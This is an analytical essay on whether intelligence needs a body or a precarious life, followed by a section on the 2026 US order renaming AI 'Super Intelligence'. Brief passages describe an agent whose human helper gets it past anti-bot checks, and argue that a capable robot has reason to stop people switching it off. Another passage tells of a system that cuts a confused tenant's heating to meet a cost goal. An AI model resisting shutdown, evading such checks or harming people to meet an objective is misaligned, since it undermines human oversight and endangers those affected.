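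Chalmers also thinks that a pure thinker would be severely limited. He grants that the concept of red may consist partly of sensory representation, and that nobody can think about water without some connection to the environment. The necessity claim may therefore be true of some concepts even if it is false of thought in general. Language models are not pure thinkers, because they receive text from outside, which one could call a kind of sense.

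Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, defend a narrower version of the claim that understanding requires a body. They regard embodiment as essential, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, to the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. GPT-6 Astra has produced research-level mathematics without a body, which makes this hard to believe of proofs, though the same reasoning may not apply to symphonies or scientific theories.

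### Grounding without limbs

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between Harnad's and Chalmers's. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols. They treat intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, causal understanding and learning from experience, and argue that a purely digital agent could have all four.

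They think prediction requires no grounding, as language models have shown, but that having goals, understanding causes and learning from experience do. An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and symbols alone don't make one situation better than another. To understand causes, it must act and observe what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback on whether it is doing well. But AlphaGo Zero got all of this from its simulated board, where a move has consequences and one side wins.

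Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with an agent that lives on the internet and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It can write and run code, keep notes in files, sell small programs and compare how much each line of work earns. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past checks designed to keep out bots, but only on the agent's instructions.

Ma and Narayanan's disagreement with believers in embodiment is partly about words. The agent has no limbs, but it is embodied in the sense that it acts and senses the results. The kittens carried passively in Held and Hein's experiment lacked this loop, and they were the ones that failed to learn, even though they had limbs. Anyone who thinks the loop is what matters could accept nearly everything Ma and Narayanan say. The helper also complicates the example, because the agent relies on a person's hands and legal identity at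 the points where it most needs them.

The argument that understanding doesn't require a body is strongest for digital work, where the agent can check its ideas against the same environment in which it has to succeed, and weaker elsewhere. Ma and Narayanan concede that a sense of how physical things behave may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require that sense. That is true by their definition, but the domains in Bostrom's definition include surgery, plumbing and looking after a small child. A system could get some of the physical sense needed for these from videos, simulations and other people's reports, as GPT-4 apparently learned something about touch, but nobody has shown that it could get enough without sensors and limbs of its own.

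## Whether knowing takes a living body that has something at stake

Some critics who say that language models lack a body use "embodied" to mean alive. They hold that things matter only to a being that must keep itself in existence, and that a being to which nothing matters cannot really know anything. A robot with cameras, hands and a sense of touch would therefore not satisfy them, though it would satisfy many other critics.

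In a Newswise release about a paper he co-wrote, Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense of the word. But he thinks it isn't intelligent in the way people are, because language models "don't give a damn". People care about their own survival and the world they live in, while language models, he says, care about nothing, including whether their sentences are true.

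Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, explain why limbs alone would make little difference. They argue that a program without a body could learn about cause and effect from a large enough collection of recordings, though collecting them might take enormous effort. Enthusiasts for robots often say that a machine must act on the world to learn this. A robot may learn faster, but people have still chosen its sensors, its motors and its task. It will not turn its light sensors into smoke detectors, however useful that would be, unless its design already allows for it. Living things grow and repair the bodies they depend on, and over time they can come to sense things their ancestors could not. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that cannot move at all might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

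This is a substantial concession. If recordings can replace movement, then acting and perceiving in a loop is only a convenient way to learn, and the whole case for embodiment depends on what is special about being alive.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The best-developed account of what is special about a living body comes from enactivism, the view that a mind is something an organism does in keeping itself alive in its environment. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes four kinds of enactivism, one of which says only that perception depends on action. The classical kind, which began with the biologist Francisco Varela, bases thinking on the way living things organise themselves. The philosophers Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed it further. Their usual example is a bacterium in water where sugar is unevenly spread.

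The bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to build proteins and a membrane. The membrane holds the chemicals close enough together to react, and the reactions keep repairing the membrane. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes its own parts and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

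Self-production is also precarious, because a bacterium, unlike a stone, falls apart if it stops working. *Pregnant Agencies* describes a tension that the organism can never permanently resolve, because it has to stay separate from its surroundings while exchanging material with them. A bacterium's membrane has to let some material through, or the bacterium would starve, but not everything, or nothing would separate it from its surroundings.

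Di Paolo saw a gap in this account. A bacterium is either producing itself or not, so autopoiesis alone cannot make one situation better than another for a bacterium that is still alive. As *An enactive account of placebo effects* explains, he therefore added *adaptivity*, an organism's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment in ways that help to keep it alive. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. While swimming, it compares the sugar concentration with the level a few seconds earlier, and it delays the next tumble if the level is rising. It therefore swims for longer when it is heading towards more sugar, and so drifts towards the sugar although it cannot aim at it.

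Sugar would have the same weight and shape in a lifeless universe, but it is food only in relation to something that feeds on it. Enactivists say that a bacterium's needs give its surroundings meaning, which they call *sense-making*. *Knowing Groundlessness* describes how this sorts encounters into those that are good for the organism, bad for it or irrelevant. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* gives the example of a honeybee, for which an ultraviolet pattern on a flower indicates pollen. Classical enactivists hold that this sorting is already a simple form of knowing.

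Work by the biochemist Julius Adler in the 1960s complicates this example. He found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, so it responds to whatever fits its receptors rather than to nourishment itself. An enactivist can correctly answer that the receptors exist because ancestors that had them ate better. But in that case evolution connected the signal with the need, and training might connect a machine's signals with success in a similar way.

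Criticism also comes from within enactivism. *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* calls the story of a lone cell swimming towards food a "narrative myth", and warns against confusing distinctions that the cell draws with those that only an observer draws. The cell may separate itself from everything else through its behaviour, but only the scientist sees a dish, a liquid and a source of glucose.

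### From staying alive to knowing

Applied to machines, the enactivist argument has three premises:

1. Knowing about the world requires picking out what is relevant.
2. Nothing is relevant to a being without needs.
3. Only a being that must keep itself alive has needs.

It follows that a machine that doesn't have to keep itself alive knows nothing about the world.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) defend a full version of this argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They say organisms live in a "large world", where any number of things might matter and problems are seldom defined in advance, while algorithms work in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. Chess is a small world because its rules define every legal move and what counts as winning. A woman who smells smoke in an office has no such rules. She has to work out whether there is a problem, and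 whether it concerns the toaster or the wiring, before she can reason about what to do. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization" and think every organism can do it.

What is relevant depends on the organism as well as the world. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, has to drill through water as if through syrup. A porpoise in the same sea hardly notices that water is sticky, but it needs flippers and a streamlined body.

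Jaeger and colleagues argue that someone who wanted nothing, and for whom nothing was good or bad, could not find anything relevant. They trace motivation to fragility and mortality. Engineers can impose a goal on a machine from outside, but in their view this only imitates the motivation of a creature that may die. They also claim that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep redefining one another.

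The premise that knowing requires relevance is sound, and Dreyfus had already used something like it against programmers who tried to list every fact about driving on ice. But "relevant" can mean two things. Ice is relevant to a driving program because the program will fail if it ignores the ice. It is relevant to a human driver also because she may be hurt. If "relevant" means only that something affects success at a task, knowledge does require relevance, but a system without needs can have it. If it means that something matters to the system itself, relevance may well require needs, but then someone has to show that knowledge requires this kind of relevance. The argument works only if the word has the same meaning throughout, and either meaning leaves one premise in doubt.

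The claim that needs come only from a precarious life is also open to question. A prisoner on hunger strike has a goal that overrides his need for food. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the bacterium as a model of agency, because it produces itself, has its own norms and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. But the paper allows that a mental life, or a life of movement and perception, can also support agency. It describes people as a "mesh of habits" whose goals go beyond biological values. If habits can give a being its own goals, metabolism may not be the only thing that can. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that only living creatures have ever acquired such habits. That is true so far, but a machine might acquire goals in a different way.

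For Chemero, caring begins with one's own survival. Alison Gopnik instead studies the care that parents give, which she treats as a distinct form of intelligence. A good carer helps someone else pursue goals that the carer may not share, and often puts that person's needs first. A mother who goes hungry so that her child can eat is not maintaining herself. Evolution can explain why parents do this, but the example shows that having something at stake is different from fearing for one's own life.

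### Four decks of cards

If caring helps people to know what to do, those who lose some of their emotional reactions should make bad decisions even when they can still reason. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks this happens to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain low behind the forehead. Many of them have largely intact intellects but weak emotional reactions, and they manage their lives badly. According to Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, the body's emotional reactions to past outcomes return when a person faces a similar choice. A bad feeling then works as an alarm, sometimes without the person noticing it.

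His group at the University of Iowa used a card game to test the idea. A player gets $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. One of the bad decks gives nine wins in a row before its first penalty, which is $1,250.

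In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested healthy people and patients on the game. They measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, and stopped the game after 20 cards and then every ten to ask what the players knew. Healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 on average, and those who could eventually explain the game did so by about card 80. But healthy players began to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they had a hunch. The patients never began to sweat before risky choices, and several of them kept choosing the bad decks after working out which ones they were.

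Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The Iowa group had asked only open questions, such as what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland gave one group of 20 students those questions and reproduced the main results. They asked another 20 to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of the second group showed that they knew which decks had done best for them so far. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland also noted that in the 1997 data, the players' preference for good decks before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

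Other studies weakened the case further. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings, players sweated more before choosing from the *good* decks, so the sweating may reflect risk rather than a warning. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks looked less attractive at the start. The patients then did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that in the original game they had trouble giving up a choice that had once paid well.

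Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis concerns emotional signals, conscious or not, and doesn't require people to choose well before they know why. Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured sweating, and their results leave open why patients who know the right answer still choose wrongly. Bechara and colleagues think that changing course requires an emotional "stop" signal. This is possible, but if every failure to change course is attributed to a missing emotion, few results could count against the hypothesis.

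So the game provides some evidence that emotion helps people act on what they know, but poor evidence that the body knows the answer first. Emotion does not always help, either. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

A very simple program that draws ten cards from each deck and then stays with whichever has paid best would also do well at the game. After 40 cards its gains and losses would cancel out, and the other 60 cards would bring in an average of $25 each, so it would finish about $1,500 ahead. The program has no body and nothing at stake. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that the game is a small world, in which the experimenters have already decided that money is what counts.

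### Relevance from a training objective

Language models work in a much larger world than that program, and nobody gives them a list of what is relevant. They are trained to predict the next word in a text. A model can better predict how a detective explains a murder if it picks out the muddy boots in chapter two and ignores the wallpaper. Training for better prediction is enough to favour models that make such distinctions, even though it gives them nothing to gain or fear.

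*Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. It still treats relevance as depending on the task and emerging through continued interaction with the environment. John Vervaeke, who proposed the theory with colleagues in 2012, co-wrote Jaeger's argument that no algorithm can capture relevance realization completely, but an incomplete method can still be very useful.

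The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are a fair test of part of the disagreement, because GPT-6 Astra had to work out the goal for itself and still solved most of them. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the puzzles have a fixed screen and a fixed set of moves, and that a model cannot decide a puzzle is a waste of time and do something else. A person does have more freedom to choose which problems to work on, but the model still made sense of problems that nobody had explained to it.

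Chemero's complaint about truth has a similar answer. Training a model only to predict text doesn't specifically reward true sentences, and language models do invent things. But developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the checker rejects every faulty proof, the model can learn to produce sound ones without caring about soundness. This works less well where no one can check the answer, as with much advice about careers or marriages.

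### Building a machine that can die

Engineers could also accept the enactivist argument and try to build a machine that has something to lose. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as an animal's body does. Such a robot could judge events by their effect on its own survival, and Man and Damasio thought this might lead to something like feelings.

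Beaulieu and Kriegman object that fragility is not enough. A soufflé can collapse, but it does nothing to prevent this. A phone can sound an alarm when its battery is low, but running down does not harm it. They add that existing robots with vulnerable bodies mostly just tolerate damage. Some can rearrange their remaining parts, but none grows new structures as an animal does.

Still, Beaulieu and Kriegman do not think the goal is impossible, and they describe an early step towards it. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a solution by passing electricity through it. He supplied more current to the circuits that responded usefully to sound, and the device became sensitive to vibration although none of its parts had been designed as an ear. Chemists have also made some progress. *A Matter of Time* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader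 on self-reproducing artificial cells that contain nothing biological. Reproducing in a laboratory dish is much less than looking after oneself in a changing world, but the result makes it harder to argue that only biology can do such things.

The independent writer Dan Bruiger observes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021) that an organism's cells maintain themselves, as the whole organism does, while a machine might repair itself and yet consist of parts that cannot. Making a robot soft would not remove this difference. Bruiger agrees with the enactivists that things matter to organisms because organisms depend precariously on their surroundings, but he worries more about what would happen if engineers built a machine that pursued its own existence, since its goals might conflict with those of its makers. He had already argued in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*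 (2018) that there is an unavoidable trade-off between a machine's autonomy and people's control of it.

However, a machine doesn't need a life it could lose in order to resist control. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to stop people from doing that. A body that it had to keep alive would give it another reason.

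### Life as computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, rejects the contrast between life and machines. According to a review on the Greek site Liberal.gr, he argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* that brains are literally computers. He thinks prediction is the basis of intelligence in all living things, including bacteria, which predict events that affect their survival. If he is right, bacteria and language models do the same kind of thing, though they are made of different materials.

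His evidence includes an experiment with a programming language that has only eight commands. He and his team filled 64-byte tapes with random code. A computer picked two tapes, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and put them back, then repeated this millions of times. Little happened at first, but loops appeared after about a million repetitions, and after about five million the collection had changed into code that copied itself.

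The experiment shows that copying can begin without a designer intending it. But copying differs from autopoiesis, in which a system maintains itself. A mule maintains itself all its life, although it usually cannot reproduce. The tapes copy themselves but have no equivalent of hunger and do nothing to maintain the computer they run on.

One can also accept the enactivists' biology without accepting their conclusion about computers. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) starts from Maturana and Varela's view that all living organisms have cognition, and describes that cognition, even in bacteria, as information processing.

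Jaeger and colleagues reply that people who call life a computation confuse a model with the thing it models. A computer can simulate many natural processes approximately, but it doesn't follow that those processes are computations. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't get anyone wet. However, a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill produces the real total. If knowing is like adding, a good enough simulation of knowing is real knowing. Intelligence in Bostrom's functional sense is like adding, because only the result counts, but consciousness may be more like a storm, which a simulation doesn't produce.

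### Consciousness and moral status

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. He defends a form of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. In his account, the brain's oldest task is to keep the body alive, which it does partly by predicting the body's internal state, and emotions and the basic sense of being a self come from these predictions. This is close to Cosmelli and Thompson's reasons for doubting that a brain in a vat could do without a body, but Seth's claim is about experience. He thinks people expect AI to become conscious as it becomes more intelligent because the two go together in humans, and that machines could be intelligent without being conscious. His view implies that AI of the present kind is unlikely to be conscious, but sets no limit on how intelligent it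 could become.

Seth does not claim to have proved this, and nobody knows which properties of living things would be essential. Many philosophers and scientists think that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, whatever carried it out. Even Bruiger, who puts great weight on autopoiesis (self-production), says that it does not by itself imply consciousness.

The disagreement matters for moral status, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake. Most philosophers who write about this think the capacity to suffer or enjoy is enough for moral status, and many think it is also necessary. Intelligence is irrelevant by that standard, which gives moral status to a newborn baby but not to a chess program. If Seth is right, people probably owe nothing to today's AI systems for the systems' own sake, and the same could be true of a superintelligent one. If computation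 is enough for consciousness, a language model might have moral status without having a living body.

No accepted test can tell these cases apart, and a mistake in either direction could be serious. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot suffers may make sacrifices for a product or trust its maker too much. If a chatbot does suffer and people don't believe it, they may cause suffering in a great many copies at once. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them.

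Having needs is not enough by this standard either. The bacterium has needs if anything does, yet hardly anyone thinks that boiling water wrongs the bacteria in it. Enactivists may have found where caring begins but not where suffering begins. Still, a robot like the one Man and Damasio proposed would be a harder case than any chatbot, because it would have some of the properties that Seth associates with consciousness. Beaulieu and Kriegman suggest that people could direct such machines by making their survival depend on useful work, but admit that this might be unpalatable if the machines deserved ethical consideration. Bruiger notes that evolving robots by natural selection would mean destroying generations of them "wastefully (and painfully)". These concerns give engineers a good reason to build machines that feel nothing, if such machines can do the same work.

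### Ability without caring

For many kinds of work, a machine that feels nothing may be enough. Caring directs people's attention, helps them decide when to stop, and can keep a scientist working on a problem for twenty years. In a machine, other things can do these jobs, as the rules of Go and a great deal of computing time did in AlphaGo Zero, which had no feelings. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals a capable system might have. Chemero's point is that the system may not care about any of them. It could still pursue one extremely well without caring about it.

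The lack of caring is more serious when people have specified the wrong goal or forgotten to mention something. Suppose a landlord asks an AI system to reduce the heating bill for a block of flats without increasing complaints. The system finds that it can turn down the heating in the flats of tenants who never complain. One of them is an old man who is too confused to use the telephone. A decent caretaker who knew this would leave his heating on, whatever the landlord said about the bill. The system may also know this, and may even correctly predict that he will fall ill, but his illness will not affect what it does unless its training or instructions have given his health some weight.

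## What calling machines superintelligent does to law, business and public judgement

President Donald Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, and a week later he ordered US federal agencies to use it. The name would cover the system that turned down the old man's heating, as well as a program that recommends films. A system need not exceed people in any domain to qualify, whereas Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean something that greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains.

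### The order and its reasons

Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the UN that American documents would adopt "Super Intelligence" as a "much more accurate term", and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he objected to the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake".

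He has a point about the old name. "Artificial" can mean real but made by people, as in "artificial light", or it can mean imitation, as in "artificial flowers". Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early draughts program, disliked the term because he thought it made the work sound phony. But this is an argument for a name such as "machine intelligence". Replacing "artificial" with "super" also adds a claim about how good the intelligence is.

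The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, gives different reasons. It states that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they increasingly amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field. It says the government's vocabulary should therefore reflect these technologies' capabilities and the "limitless opportunities" they create. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence".

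These reasons compare the technology with what its founders expected, whereas Bostrom's definition compares it with what people can do. A machine could exceed every expectation of the 1950s and still be worse than a ten-year-old at most things. Even the comparison with the founders is doubtful, because they expected a great deal. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a research proposal of 31 August 1955 by John McCarthy and three colleagues, who wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They hoped for significant progress in a single summer, but were wrong about the timing.

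Another motive for the new name, according to Hindustan Times, is to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, which people blame for rising electricity prices and lost jobs. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### A broad definition under a grand name

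The order's reasons concern "today's frontier systems", meaning the most capable ones, but its definition covers far more. Until the president or Congress decides otherwise, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to U.S. Code's *Definitions*, this covers any machine-based system that serves "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding something that affects a real or virtual environment. The definition sets no minimum level of ability.

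Good and Bostrom worried about machines that might escape human control. Because the government's definition refers to human-defined objectives, someone could argue that such a machine was no longer "Super Intelligence" if it came to pursue objectives that nobody had given it. A lawyer would probably answer that people had set its training objective, and a court might well agree. Still, the definition was written for ordinary software and fits the original meaning of the word badly.

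The order changes very little in law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order alters no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. The firm advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals to the government, but suggests they may want to keep the old term when citing an existing law.

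Agencies have mostly complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was updating its language, and the Food and Drug Administration began using the new terms on 16 November but said that companies submitting information to it had no new duties. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security rewrote their websites but left traces of the old name, and that Trump himself said "AI" in an October interview. Anyone searching federal documents for policy on chatbots will now need to search for both the old and new terms.

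The order also gave the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, and the order doesn't specify whether it should be published.

Both a narrow and a broad definition of "Super Intelligence" would cause problems. If the definition covers only the most capable systems, the landlord's heating program will have no official name, because the order also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term "Artificial Intelligence". If the definition stays broad, it will not reflect the capabilities that were the reason for the change.

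A new statutory definition could change which products existing AI laws cover, but only Congress can enact one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses, so the new Congress is unlikely to simply adopt the president's wording.

### A rule for companies that does not yet exist

Trump has gone further than his order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Later that month he promised to ban the old term in "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 28 November he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". In the same post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy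 in language’*, he announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public.

The SEC was already using the term itself. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) described its plans in October for a roundtable on "machine-understandable data and super intelligence". The roundtable took place on 9 November, and Atkins gave the closing remarks (Newsroom America, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). But the commission had announced no formal change by the day after Trump's post, according to IBTimes UK. Its next relevant publication, on 3 December, was a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, on the "responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting", which also used the term without requiring others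 to (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The commission could pressure companies in several ways. It has some authority to define terms and to warn companies that a similar term might mislead investors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Its staff could also issue guidance and ask companies why the old word appeared in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment.

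Companies that objected to using the word would have a precedent. 72news.ru mentions a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording. The case concerned minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, and some manufacturers had to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". American courts usually let governments demand plain facts, such as how much a company owes, but "super" looks more like an opinion. William Birdthistle, a former director of the SEC's investment management division, doubted that the agency could secure compliance even if it used all its tools. According to The Atlantic, the word was more likely to become a test of loyalty.

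A mandatory term would also work against the commission's purpose. In 2024 it penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. Suppose a lender scores borrowers with a simple statistical program and has to tell shareholders that it uses super intelligence. The statement would be true under the statutory definition, but a shareholder who knew the older meaning would think the lender owned something nobody has yet built. If the shareholder lost money and sued, the lender could argue in its defence that the government had chosen the word.

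A better way to make companies precise is to have them define their terms. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* describes a recommendation from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee that each company define what it means by "Artificial Intelligence" in its disclosures and report any arrangements its board has for overseeing the technology. Shareholders could learn from these disclosures whatever name the company used for the technology.

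### One ban under two meanings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They used the word for systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so companies could still sell chatbots and research cancer drugs under the prohibition. If the word had the broader meaning the government gave it in 2026, the prohibition would also stop work on spam filters.

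Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill on superintelligence on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's UN speech. According to Roll Call, the bill would ban superintelligence that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had made safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

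An official who mechanically replaced the old words with the new term would describe a Department of Super Intelligence that bans some super intelligence and licenses the rest. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. His statements are consistent if superintelligence is a special kind of AI, but they would confuse someone who has learned that it is the new name for all AI. The space and capital letters in Trump's term might help a careful reader, but listeners can't hear them, and Roll Call writes the term as one word.

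A court would have less trouble, because the order applies to non-statutory documents and a judge would apply the definition in the bill. The confusion is more likely to affect voters and pollsters. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. If a pollster now asks about "super intelligence" and support for a ban falls, people may have changed their minds, or they may think the ban would take away a program they use at work.

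Trump's remark at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" has the same ambiguity. He added that the United States was leading China by a lot. If he meant AI in general, he was comparing existing products. If he meant Bostrom's superintelligence, he was claiming a lead in building a machine that may be impossible to control, so building it first might not count as winning.

The bill joins its two criteria for superintelligence with "or", so a program that could design a lethal virus might be illegal as superintelligence even if it were useless at everything else. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This could cover a poker program, which deceives humans whenever it bluffs. Lawmakers could exclude harmless cases, but then the exclusions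 would determine what is legal more than the word "superintelligence" would.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the order, avoids this difficulty. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the accord's commitments concern "frontier models". Companies that train and deploy such models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent committee of the board. These measures would be excessive for a film recommender, so the commitments needed a narrower term than "super intelligence".

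### A goal becomes a product

Technology companies began using the word "superintelligence" well before the government did. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team later that year. These names described what the companies hoped to build.

Some technology companies have adapted the meaning of "superintelligence" to suit their plans. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2025 about "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their own goals and be better friends. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control and often specialise in one field, such as medicine. A machine that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but cannot do anything else would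 not meet Nick Bostrom's definition.

The order made it easier to apply the word to products that already exist. *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, a Tom's Guide article relaying a CNBC report, describes companies' third-quarter earnings calls in 2026. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said "super intelligence" where they would once have said "AI". The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still said "AI". Musk also renamed his AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

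Musk and Zuckerberg may have wanted to please the president or may have liked the word, and we cannot tell which from an earnings call. Either way, the word now makes their claims harder for investors to interpret. When the head of a company with a laboratory named after superintelligence says that super intelligence increased advertising revenue, he may mean only that the company's software chose better advertisements. He could easily remove the doubt by saying what the software did and how much revenue that added.

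### Whether a name changes trust

Amanda Caswell, who wrote both Tom's Guide articles, worries that people who hear "superintelligence" will assume a chatbot knows better than they do, and so check its answers less carefully. Her concern is plausible, but experiments on similar labels have given mixed results.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether people judge automated decision-making differently depending on what it is called. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they varied the term used for the system. The term affected how complex people thought such systems were and how they evaluated them in use, including how much they trusted them.

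In a 2024 study, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. Some descriptions used words that suit a person, such as verbs of thinking or communicating, and others described the same products in more mechanical language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions, though results varied with the kind of product and wording. The result gives critics of such language, including Bender, reason to be careful about claiming that it increases trust.

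The label "AI" can also put people off. In another 2024 study, Mesut Cicek and colleagues found that American adults were less willing to buy products and services when the description mentioned artificial intelligence. The effect was stronger for risky purchases, and lower emotional trust partly explained it. Trump may therefore be right that the old name is bad for business, but this doesn't show that the new one is better.

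None of these experiments tested the term "super intelligence", which could plausibly work in either direction. It may suggest expertise and make people defer to the machine, or it may remind them of films in which such machines take over. All three experiments also relied mainly on what people said about systems they had only read about. A more informative experiment would give three groups the same chatbot, with the same mistakes in its answers, labelled "computer program", "AI" or "super intelligence", and count how many mistakes each group caught.

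Opinion surveys do not fill the gap. On 19 September Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", and then used none of them. His followers are also not a representative sample of the public. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. AI clearly remained an issue for voters after the new name was introduced, but the name was only six weeks old and could not change their electricity bills.

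### Hype and distraction

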